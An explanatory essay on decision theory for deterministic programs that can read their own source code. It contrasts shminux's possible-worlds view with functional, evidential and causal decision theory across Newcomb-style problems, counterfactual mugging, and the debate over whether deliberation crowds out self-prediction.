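# Do agents that read a game's source code make decisions, or only learn which world they are in?

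## What do the two sides disagree about?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. Most of the theory assumes that there is more than one thing the agent could do. This assumption becomes awkward when the agent is a computer program, and more so when the program can read its own source code.

```
game():
    if agent(text of this whole file) = 0:
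        pay 5
    else:
        pay 10

agent(text):
    ...
    return 0 or 1
```

The file contains two procedures, `game` and `agent`. `game` calls `agent`, passes it the text of the entire file, and awards 5 if `agent` returns 0 and 10 if it returns 1. Suppose `agent` always stops and returns 0 or 1. While it runs, `agent` can search the text, which includes the payoff rule, the line where `game` calls `agent`, and `agent`'s own instructions.

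A program's source code is its full text, and a program is deterministic when its source code and inputs together fix its output. `agent` returns the same number every time it runs on the same file. Whether that number is 0 or 1 is therefore a fact before anyone runs `agent`, much as the thousandth digit of pi is a fact before anyone calculates it. But at that point, neither `agent` nor anyone else has calculated the output.

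In the decision view, `agent` has two options, compares what they pay and selects one, and a theorist can ask which ways of comparing do well across many such games. In the observer's view, `agent` was only ever going to return one number, and running it reveals whether the actual world is the one that pays 5 or the one that pays 10, so describing this as selecting adds nothing. It is hard to say what the two sides disagree about, because they could watch the same run and agree about every step.

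### Some working vocabulary

A possible world is a complete way things might be, given what someone knows. There are two possible worlds for someone who has not run the file above, but only one for someone who has traced the code to the end. Utility is a number for how good a world is to an agent. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. For example, someone who thinks `agent` is 80% likely to return 1 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

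A policy is a function from everything an agent might observe to an action. If the game first showed `agent` a red or a green light, there would be four policies (always 0, always 1, and two that depend on the colour). Policies matter because other parts of a game may respond to them. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* describes a game as a tree with points where the player moves and points where chance moves. It then adds points where the path depends on the player's strategy for some situation, whether or not the player has reached it. The post places imaginary "telepathic robots" at those points, machines that have no aims of their own and can see into the player's mind. If the player is a program, a mechanism that has its source code needs no telepathy because it can run the code.

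Newcomb's problem is the best-known game of this sort. Box A contains $1,000, and box B, which is closed, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already put the million in B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only B.

One argument favours taking both. An option dominates another when it does better however the rest of the world stands, and whatever lies in box B at this point, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The opposing argument is that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, and people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Each argument goes with a formula. *Decision and foreknowledge* gives a convenient set-up, in which an act corresponds to the set of worlds where you perform it, you have a credence (a subjective probability) for every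 set of worlds, and each world has a degree of desirability. Write *P* for the credence and *u* for the desirability. Evidential decision theory ranks an act *A* by

$$V(A) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid A)\, u(w)$$

where *P(w | A)* is the probability of world *w* given that you do *A*. The formula treats the act as a piece of news and asks how good the news would be. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about:

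$$U(A) = \sum_{K} P(K)\, u(A, K)$$

Here *K* ranges over the possible states of the world that the act does not cause, such as what is already in box B, and *u(A, K)* is the utility of doing *A* in state *K*. The probability of *K* is not conditional on the act, and this changes which act the formula recommends in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. For the causal formula, let *q* be your probability that box B is full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

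The prisoner's dilemma can be set up with the same amounts. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The other player's cooperation plays the same role as the full box, and defecting dominates for the same reason two-boxing did. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation. If the players are two copies of one deterministic program with the same input, it is no longer obvious what it could mean for one to change its strategy while the other keeps its own.

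That phrase is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been otherwise. It is easy to confuse with the material conditional, a much weaker "if" used in logic. The material conditional "if A then B" means only "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. Suppose `agent` in fact returns 1. Then "if `agent` returns 0, the game pays 5" is true as a material conditional, and so is "if `agent` returns 0, the game pays a million". Read as counterfactuals, the first looks right and the second looks wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several families of analysis, including one that uses conditional probability and one that uses causal models. Deterministic programs add another difficulty. Given the program's code and input, "`agent` returns 0" is false in the way that a wrong sum is false,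 so the "if" part contradicts mathematics. Philosophers call such a conditional a counterpossible, or a logical counterfactual.

### An exchange from 2018

The plainest statement of the observer's view is *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), a post by shminux on the discussion site LessWrong. Shminux writes that physics has no place for metaphysical free will, meaning a magical ability to change the world just by deciding to. On this view, people who feel they are deciding are updating their beliefs about which world they are in. They are like passengers in a car who keep revising a map of the landscape ahead, guess well, and come to feel that they are driving. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor then becomes trivial, because no possible world contains a two-boxer with a million dollars. You are either in a world where you one-box and win or in one where you two-box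 and lose, and you find out which by deliberating.

He concedes that this is emotionally uncomfortable. He responds with a kind of compatibilism, the position that a worthwhile notion of free will can coexist with determinism. In his version, our built-in algorithm compels us to behave as if we were deciding. He also claims that the model "lets us make better decisions", and acknowledges the irony. He spends most of the post working through puzzles from *Functional decision theory*, a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by listing the possible worlds with their probabilities and utilities. He thinks this method works better than the established theories, which get agents caught up in reasoning about their own reasoning.

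One reader asked why the field did not already work this way. Another commenter replied that, to the extent that the approach is a decision theory, it is a variant of updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies without first updating on what the agent has observed. According to the commenter, it therefore has the same unsolved problems: how to construct the worlds "I am the type of person who one-boxes" and "I am the type who two-boxes"; how to handle logical uncertainty, such as a world in which the thousandth digit of pi is 2 when it isn't; and what happens when other agents are doing the same analysis.

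Shminux's answer about the two types of person was that both are possible worlds, and that you learn which one you live in by watching yourself work through the problem. That explains how to find out which world on a list is actual, but it seems to miss the commenter's question, which was how to draw up the list, and in particular what else is true in the world where you do something you don't in fact do. The commenter granted that drawing up the list takes almost no work if the problem includes a rule from policies to payoffs, as Newcomb's does. If the problem is given as raw source code, somebody has to work out which payoff belongs to the output that the code never produces.

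Shminux said that both worlds stay possible until he looks up the digit of pi. The commenter answered with a case that decision theorists call counterfactual mugging. A predictor asks you for money because the thousandth digit of pi is odd, which you have already calculated. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have rewarded you, provided it had predicted that you would pay in the odd case. Should you pay? Shminux found the question trivial, because the agent who refuses lives in the world with more utility. But that depends on listing the possible worlds after the calculation. If you list them before it, and the reward is large enough, the policy of paying does better. The advice to list the worlds does not cover when to do so. The commenter did not claim that this was unanswerable. A "dumber version of you" might still be unsure of the digit, but the commenter called it an open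 problem whether that version could also analyse the problem correctly.

After a further case, in which two players each try to list the other's worlds, shminux said that he was not proposing a decision theory. He argued that making decisions would require freedom of choice, "magically affecting the world through unphysical top-down causation", and that he was only observing which possible world has what utility for a given observer. The commenter accepted this and admitted to having read the post as recommending a way to decide. The commenter added that the two of them were interested in different problems, since the commenter's aim was to find algorithms that perform well over a variety of decision problems.

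Stopping there was courteous, but I doubt the other participants were satisfied, and the thread shows why they shouldn't have been.

One commenter remarked that not calling something a decision theory doesn't stop it from being one. Another pointed to the line in which shminux says that twins in a prisoner's dilemma would probably be smart enough to cooperate, "at least after reading this post", which sounds like advice. Shminux replied that we only feel as if we recommend things, just as we only feel as if we decide. When the original commenter guessed that shminux did want useful guidance for everyday decisions, shminux agreed and said he couldn't help it. The objection holds up, because anyone who claims that one way of modelling a problem leads to better decisions than another is comparing procedures, which is what the original commenter was trying to do.

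### Four questions in one

Part of the trouble is that the exchange slides between questions that have different answers.

Shminux cares most about whether physics leaves room for choice, and he and his main critic hardly differ on that. The critic agreed that any exact physical state can lead to only one large-scale outcome. Another participant argued that real alternatives exist because chance quantum events can grow into large-scale ones. Shminux answered that quantum mechanics would then determine the outcome, and the observer still wouldn't be choosing it. None of this matters for `agent`, which is deterministic in the example. Someone who thinks the dispute is about determinism will therefore think the example already settles it in favor of the observer's view.

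A separate question is whether "choice" is a useful description. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives, rather than look for a mysterious property in it or expect its algorithms to be indeterministic. Shminux can hardly reject this test, because he says elsewhere in the thread that he would replace "true" with "useful" and "exist" with "usefully modeled as". He also allows that we can describe a person's decision as a cause of change, just as we can describe compression as heating a gas. But he adds that the appearance of agency fades as we understand a thing better. Another participant countered with chess programs that use tree search. He understands how they work but cannot do their computations himself, so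 he still models them as selecting good moves, especially when they play better than he does. The chess example seems to me stronger than Shminux's point about understanding.

It distinguishes knowing how a program works from knowing what it will output. Someone can have all of the source code of `agent` and still not know its output.

A programmer who accepts everything in shminux's post still has to replace the dots in the body of `agent` with code, and so must decide what a choosing program should compute. If the code waits to learn what `agent` returns, it will never return anything. It could instead estimate a payoff for each output and return the output with the higher estimate, but then at least one of the estimates concerns something that does not happen. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this is why a decision theory for agents embedded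 in their environments needs counterpossibles, and they discuss two attempts to formalise them, one with graphical models and one with proof search. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues that a world in which fixed code does something else is logically incoherent, that no one has given a good account of such a world, and that reasoning about it eventually runs into a contradiction. It also acknowledges that this objection does not remove the problem that made people want logical counterfactuals.

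A commenter in the 2018 thread illustrated how such reasoning goes wrong with an imagined world in which 1 + 1 = 3. In that world, 2 = 1 + 1 = 3, but also 2 = (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) = (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4, so what holds depends on the order in which you draw the inferences. The commenter added that you can answer questions about such a world once you fix a mental model of it, but choosing the model is part of the decision problem. This didn't trouble Shminux, who thinks possible worlds are in the observer's mind and different people will go wrong in different places. That may be adequate as a description of people, but a programmer couldn't use it to write an agent.

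Finally, the two sides differ on whether to view the agent from outside or from inside. Shminux writes of the twins in the prisoner's dilemma that in a real situation "we would wait and see" which world they live in. That is sensible for an onlooker, who can assign probabilities to the two outputs of `agent`, run the file and update. `agent` is in a different position, because its own computation has to produce the fact it lacks. *Learning can be deciding* gives the example of predicting a room's temperature over the next ten minutes. The temperature depends on whether I open the windows or turn on the air conditioning, so finding out what it will be includes making a decision. Shminux takes deciding to be really a kind of learning, while this post argues that some learning is really deciding, and both descriptions can fit the room example. But learning and deciding don't always coincide.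 The post also observes that people often find they did not decide what they thought they would. Someone who settled on opening the window, and later notices that it is still shut, has learned something about herself that her deliberation did not tell her.

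## How does one analyse a decision problem by listing possible worlds?

*Decisions are not about changing the world*, by shminux, analyses decision problems by world enumeration. You list the worlds that the problem allows, give each one a probability and a utility, group the worlds in which the agent does the same thing, and compare the groups' expected utilities. Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time allows four worlds.

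| The agent takes | Box B | Probability within the group | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| only B | full | 0.99 | $1,000,000 |
| only B | empty | 0.01 | $0 |
| both | full | 0.01 | $1,001,000 |
| both | empty | 0.99 | $1,000 |

The first group has an expected payoff of $990,000 and the second $11,000, as under the evidential formula. The probabilities apply within each group, so we don't need to know how likely the agent is to take one box. But accepting the probabilities in the table above means taking a side on Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would assign a full box the same probability in both groups, and taking both boxes would then have the higher expected payoff.

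Most of shminux's other cases come from *Functional Decision Theory* by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017). One is a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, between psychological twins who know that they reason in the same way. The paper adds that the twins are in separate rooms and that neither decision causes the other. Shminux dismisses this as "meaningless verbal fluff", because twins who reason the same way can't decide differently. That leaves two worlds, one where both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000, and one where both defect and each gets $1,000. The causal argument for defecting needs the two outcomes missing from this list, because it depends on what the agent would gain by switching while her twin's choice stayed the same.

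Cooperating can be better even if the twins aren't perfect copies. Suppose they make the same choice with probability *r*, whichever choice it is. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *r* and defecting is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *r*, so cooperating is better whenever *r* is above 0.5005.

In XOR blackmail, the list of possible worlds has to include how the agent would respond to a letter she may never receive. The agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if there are no termites and she would pay, or if there are termites and she would not. The letter explains all this. Let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives.

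| The agent's policy | Termites (probability *p*) | No termites (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| pay on receiving the letter | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| refuse on receiving the letter | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

Under both policies, the agent loses the million with probability *p*. Payers also lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound, so refusing is better by $1,000(1 − *p*). As shminux points out, the top-left world is easy to leave out because nothing seems to happen in it. In that world, an agent who would have paid gets no letter and has termites anyway.

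### Where the probabilities come from

The problem statement supplies nearly everything in the table for these three cases, but not for the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but correlated with lung cancer, because an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

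The smoking lesion problem has eight possible worlds, since the agent smokes or abstains, has the lesion or doesn't, and gets cancer or doesn't. The problem statement gives the probability of cancer for people with and without the lesion. It doesn't give the probability of having the lesion for people who smoke and people who abstain, and the answer depends on those probabilities.

Suppose first that everyone enjoys smoking and that the lesion is equally likely whatever she does. Her chances of survival are the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking wins by $1,000. Now suppose that the probability of the lesion is 0.9 given that she smokes and 0.1 given that she abstains. A smoker survives with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, so smoking is worth $108,000 plus the $1,000 of pleasure, or $109,000. An abstainer survives with probability 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.892, so abstaining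 is worth $892,000. Abstaining wins even if the probability of the lesion is only a little over a tenth of a percentage point higher given that she smokes than given that she abstains.

Some versions of the problem add a condition that settles only some of the probabilities. In *Smoking Lesion*, for example, smoking and cancer are uncorrelated once we fix whether the agent has the lesion. From this we can work out how likely cancer is in each row of the table, but not how likely the rows with the lesion are.

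Shminux concludes that the agent who smokes has the higher expected utility, so he must be treating the lesion as independent of the act, or nearly so. Commenters found mistakes in his table. The probabilities didn't add up to 1, and the worlds in which the agent has neither the lesion nor cancer had a utility of 0, although she survives in them and should get the million. One commenter suggested including the probability of the lesion explicitly, and considered the lesion's independence from smoking the core of the problem. Another objected to shminux's added assumption that people without the lesion get nothing out of smoking.

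Omitting the million does not affect the comparison if the lesion is independent of the act, because it is missing from both groups and cancels out. But if we put 0.9 and 0.1 into the faulty table, smoking is worth $9,900 and abstaining $1,000, which reverses the correct result. The million belonged to the people without the lesion, and they are the only reason abstaining would be good news. A reader with only the faulty table could not tell that the verdict depends on the independence assumption.

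The obvious reason for using one probability of the lesion in both groups is that smoking doesn't cause lesions. That is a causal reason, but Shminux says that causal structure is irrelevant here. He thinks the analysis would be the same if the desire to smoke caused cancer directly, and he blames causal graphs for confusing decision theorists. The tickle defence, which goes back to Ellery Eells, offers a different justification. An agent who notices her craving for a cigarette has already learned what she can from it about the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence. This defence fits quite well with Shminux's remark that only the correlation between cancer and the desire to smoke matters, but it requires the agent to know her own desires.

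In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion problem, the lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has, and she can't tell by introspection which one it is. They find that smoking is better by $1,000 multiplied by the probability of the lesion, because the reasoning of an agent who loves smoking controls what she does only in worlds where she has the lesion. They also think the puzzle is badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone in the population followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. That is a fair complaint about the example, but for any problem, the method still leaves the person listing the worlds to decide which facts vary with the act and which stay the same.

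### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which other things in the world can also depend on. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the same function as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is a special case of it, but correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

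The theory then recommends

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = a)\big)$$

where *P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *G* for a graph of what depends on what, *x* for what she has observed and *V* for the payoff. The operation "do" sets one variable in the graph to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. Causal decision theory uses the same operation but applies it to the physical act. Functional decision theory applies it to the output of the agent's decision function, one step further back. In Newcomb's problem the prediction lies downstream of that output, so the probability of a full box moves from 0.99 to 0.01 when the agent considers taking both. In the smoking lesion problem the cancer doesn't lie downstream, so its probability stays where it was. The theory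 recommends one-boxing and smoking, a combination that neither of the older theories delivers in its standard form.

Precommitment gives a reason to treat the two problems differently. A causal decision theorist would sign a binding contract to take one box if he could do so before the predictor made her prediction, because signing would cause the box to be full. He would have no reason to sign a contract never to smoke, because it wouldn't improve his chances of survival.

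Shminux considers all this unnecessary, and lists "counter-possibilities" and "subjunctive dependence" among the epicycles that his method avoids. One commenter answered that drawing a graph doesn't commit anyone to magical causation any more than drawing a table does. The two approaches are closer than shminux suggests, since Yudkowsky and Soares compare their hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper and don't treat them as real places either. The approaches also give the same answers in the cases covered so far, because the probabilities shminux enters by hand are the ones a functional decision theorist's graph would produce.

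Yudkowsky and Soares, however, assume that the agent already has an accurate graph. They say that working out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they have no satisfactory account of what would follow if a function had an output that it does not have. Their advantage over shminux is that their formula includes a letter for the graph, so a reader can see where the difficulty lies.

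### Evidential decision theory under another name?

If every probability in the list is conditional on what the agent does, comparing the groups is the same calculation as the evidential formula, which is why the Newcomb table gives the evidential theorist's figures. One commenter on the 2018 post guessed that shminux was proposing this calculation for programs. An agent that is uncertain what its own source code will return would pick the output with the highest expected utility conditional on returning it. The commenter noted that researchers had already studied such a theory, using an algorithm called a logical inductor to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and that the theory behaves unpredictably when an agent considers an output it almost never gives.

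The cosmic ray problem, also from Yudkowsky and Soares, shows why rare acts cause trouble. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she needs a $1,000 check-up. An evidential agent who is nearly certain that she will take the $1 reasons that if she takes the $100, a ray has probably hit her and she will need the check-up. She therefore takes the $1, as she expected.

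Shminux gets a sensible answer by grouping the worlds according to what the agent *tries* to take. If a ray strikes with probability *p* whichever she tries for, trying for the $100 is better by $99 × (1 − 2*p*), which is positive when *p* is below one half. If he had grouped the worlds by what she ends up with, he would have had the evidential agent's problem. His choice is reasonable, but the instruction to group worlds by what the agent does could mean either grouping.

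The method matches evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. It differs in the smoking lesion and cosmic ray problems because shminux leaves out correlations that an evidential agent would take into account. In XOR blackmail, the two approaches use the same correlations but still disagree, because an evidential agent who has received the letter considers only worlds in which she has received it. In those worlds, there are no termites and she loses $1,000 if she pays, whereas there are termites and she loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. Shminux lists the possible worlds before the letter arrives, and he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse matters by asking what she should do once she has it.

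### Worlds that observation has ruled out

Whether to keep such worlds on the list matters in several of the other problems too. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Shminux assumes that the driver never mistakes an honest promise for a lie, so an agent who will pay always gets the ride and loses $1,000. One who won't pay dies 99% of the time, for an average loss of $990,000. Paying is far better if you count the worlds in which the agent never leaves the desert. Once she has reached the city, those worlds are no longer possible, and not paying saves her $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal and evidential agents would both refuse to pay at that point, so the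 driver will probably detect the lie and leave them in the desert.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are see-through, and the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent would take only B when it is full. Suppose she is right 99% of the time and the agent takes both boxes whenever B is empty. Then a policy of taking only B when it is full is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and a policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who sees that B is full and considers only the worlds where it is full gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking only B. Shminux recommends the policy of taking only B and calls the word "transparent" superfluous.

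Shminux ranks one-boxing higher even when the agent sees that box B is full. If the predictor never made mistakes, he could defend this without counting any ruled-out worlds. No world would contain both a full box and an agent who takes the extra $1,000, so the only world left after she sees the full box would be one where she takes B alone. But if the predictor is 99% accurate, the world in which she sees a full box and takes both is rare but possible, and it is the best one on the list. Shminux congratulates anyone in that world on having fooled the predictor, yet he can rank one-boxing higher only by counting worlds in which the box is empty, which the agent has already ruled out.

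Counting worlds that the agent knows she is not in can lose her a lot of money. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish material costing the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so a functional decision theorist refuses. She refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when she knows that the prediction was wrong and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

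Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem in which even an agent with the right policy can face a choice where following it only loses money. A predictor known to be honest has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and he asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, he would have given you $10,000 if he predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet him again. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying loses $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, you should refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory but pay under updateless decision theory, because your policy also affects what happens after heads.

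Shminux's refusal to pay is hard to square with his other answers.

| Case | List drawn up before the observation | List drawn up after it | Shminux |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail, letter received | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | pay | refuse | pay |
| Transparent Newcomb (99% accuracy), B full | take only B | take both | take only B |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | pay | refuse | refuse |

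One can follow either rule consistently. Someone who always lists the worlds in advance pays the mugger, and someone who always lists them afterwards breaks the promise to the driver. Shminux lists them in advance for the cases in his post but afterwards for the mugging, which a commenter raised, and he gives no reason for the change. He might have found one if he had worked out the mugging in a table, as he did the other cases.

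### When the coin is a digit of π

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin, which could have landed the other way, with a digit of π, as the commenter did in the exchange with shminux. It keeps Nesov's stakes and uses the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8. The predictor asks for $100 because the digit is even. If you list the possible worlds before calculating the digit and give each parity a probability of one half, the policy of paying still has an expected value of $4,950, but the world where the digit is odd is mathematically impossible.

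This causes a practical difficulty for the predictor. For example, the next digit is 5, so an agent whose program calculates the digit and pays if it is odd will pay when the program is run. But to decide whether the agent gets the $10,000, the predictor needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. The post suggests that the predictor replace the test "is the digit odd?" with "false" and run the altered program. The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets no reward.

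A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a digit of π were different, because the result depends on how and where the predictor cuts the program. An agent who knew the predictor's method could rewrite itself to give whatever answer earned the money. The objection doesn't apply if the program takes the digit's parity as an input, since the predictor can then tell it "even" and watch what it does, but it applies in full if the agent checks the digit itself. A participant in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the problem is then not even well defined, because an agent that checked an odd digit would have found that it was odd.

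Refusing to consider the impossible world can also cause problems. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an agent that is too weak to calculate the digit and has to write a more powerful one. The weak agent thinks the two parities are equally likely, so it wants its successor to pay. To the successor, the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1, so by default it would refuse. The notes suggest that a good decision theory might inherit the probabilities of its less capable creators and use them when it faces a mugging, but still calculate the digit when somebody offers it an ordinary bet. A list of worlds can't contain that instruction, so it has to come from whoever decides when the agent should draw up the list and how much it should know at that point.

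### Predictors who punish a way of deciding

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory does best in every situation, since somebody could always punish agents for using it. Shminux thinks that listing worlds avoids this problem. In his example, a predictor gives nothing to an agent who uses decision theory DT1 and $100 to one who uses DT2, and on another occasion it reverses the rewards. An agent who always uses the same theory collects $100 in total, while one who uses whichever theory the predictor is rewarding collects $200. The list shows which agent always wins, and shminux takes this to be a kind of immunity to such punishment.

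Commenters replied that a predictor could punish people for listing worlds and picking the best one, and Shminux asked for a mechanism. In the mechanism he was given, a predictor makes a perfect copy of an agent A, who lists worlds, and shows the copy a red button and a blue button. The predictor says that he has predicted which button A will press, and that pressing the other one earns $1,000,000. He then ends the copy and makes A the same offer. A reasons as the copy did and presses the same button, so A gets nothing. An agent B who presses at random gets $500,000 on average. An agent C whose rule is to do the opposite of A gets the $1,000,000 every time.

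Another participant objected that this amounted to a predictor who dislikes A and never gives A any money. The critics agreed. They were arguing that such a problem is unfair to A and doesn't measure how well A decides, and that listing worlds doesn't protect A from it. Shminux answered that a world in which A wins was never possible for A. That is correct, but it only explains why A can't avoid the loss, whereas he had claimed that A would avoid it.

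It is hard to say what makes the two-button game unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem passes, they argue, because the predictor cares whether you take one box, not why. Now suppose A presses red in the two-button game. Then blue pays a million to anyone who presses it and red pays nobody, so this game appears to pass too. But A can't take advantage of that rule, because if A had pressed blue, red would have been the button that paid.

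Yudkowsky and Soares discuss such a game, in which somebody punishes everyone who acts like Fiona, their functional decision theorist. They think it would be fairer to compare how she does with how Carl, a causal decision theorist, does in a game where somebody punishes everyone who acts like him. They don't know how to translate one game into the other in general, or whether a matching game always exists.

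## Can you deliberate about an act while predicting it?

Unlike the tables of possible worlds, the observer's view seems to require a probability that the agent takes one box. If deciding is only finding out which world is actual, an agent halfway through deliberating should be able to say that she has a credence of 0.6 in taking one box, and to revise that number as she thinks, just as she would revise a forecast of rain.

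Several philosophers say that an agent can't predict an act while deliberating about it. Their slogan, from Isaac Levi, is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two forms of this claim. On the weak thesis, an agent who is choosing among some options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1. This is fairly easy to accept, since it is odd to deliberate about something you are certain you won't do. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all, not even an intermediate one such as 0.6. The strong thesis applies only to the chooser while she is choosing. Onlookers may put a probability on her act, and Levi lets her put one on choices she will make later.

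Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) quotes an older source, Frank Ramsey. Ramsey held that other people can treat your present act as a sign of the past, but that for you it affects only the probability of the future. He called one's present action "the only ultimate contingency". In Newcomb's problem, a friend who sees you reach for one box can infer that it is full, but on Ramsey's view you can't draw that inference while you reach. Hájek rejects the thesis that you can't predict an act while deliberating about it, and he doesn't find an argument for it in Ramsey's remark. An agent with no evidence about what she will do could still start from a prior probability, and Hájek thinks Ramsey would have been happy with that.

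### A bet on your own act

A standard way to measure your credence is to see which bets you accept. If you would pay at most 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.8. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for your own acts, because how attractive you find a bet on your own act depends on how much you would gain from the bet, not on the odds.

Suppose act A is worth $10 to an agent and act B is worth $10.20. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she does A. If she declines, she does B and has $10.20. If she buys the ticket for a price *p* and does A, she has $11 − *p*, so the ticket is worth buying at any price below $0.80. This calculation doesn't use her credence in A before the offer. The 80 cents is the $1 prize minus the 20 cents she gives up by doing A instead of B, so it reflects a difference in utility.

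Changing the prize makes it clear that the 80 cents is not a credence of 0.8.

| Prize | Most she would pay for a ticket on A | Price as a share of the prize | Most that someone 80% sure of rain would pay for a ticket on rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.30 | 0.60 | $0.40 |
| $1 | $0.80 | 0.80 | $0.80 |
| $2 | $1.80 | 0.90 | $1.60 |
| $10 | $9.80 | 0.98 | $8.00 |

She would also sell a ticket on A for one cent, because she could then do B and never pay out. She would pay up to $1 for a $1 ticket on B, since she prefers B anyway and would get the dollar back. So her top buying prices for the two $1 tickets add up to $1.80, although she will do only one of the acts and her credences in them should add up to 1.

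Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from the price an agent would pay for a bet on her preferred act, B. If credences are betting rates, an agent who would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if she does B must be certain that she will do B. By the weak thesis, the alternative, A, is then no longer open to her. The same thing happens in every choice, so the inferior options are always closed before the principles of rational choice can rule them out, which leaves those principles with nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has credences in A and B. He says that such credences would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that they would be contradictory, because he thinks credences are for calculating expected values.

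Hájek thinks the problem is the bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would still be awake at 5 a.m. The bet changes how likely he is to fall asleep, so it can't measure how likely he was to fall asleep without it. A bet on your own choice likewise changes how likely you are to make that choice.

Rabinowicz reaches a similar conclusion, but he first points out that Spohn's argument tacitly assumes the agent is certain she will do A once she holds the ticket. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will do B anyway, she should pay at most 72 cents, not 80. So the price depends on her prediction of what she would do if she held the ticket. Spohn also can't easily assume that she is certain she will act rationally, because if she can work out which act is rational, she is then certain what she will do, which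 the weak thesis forbids.

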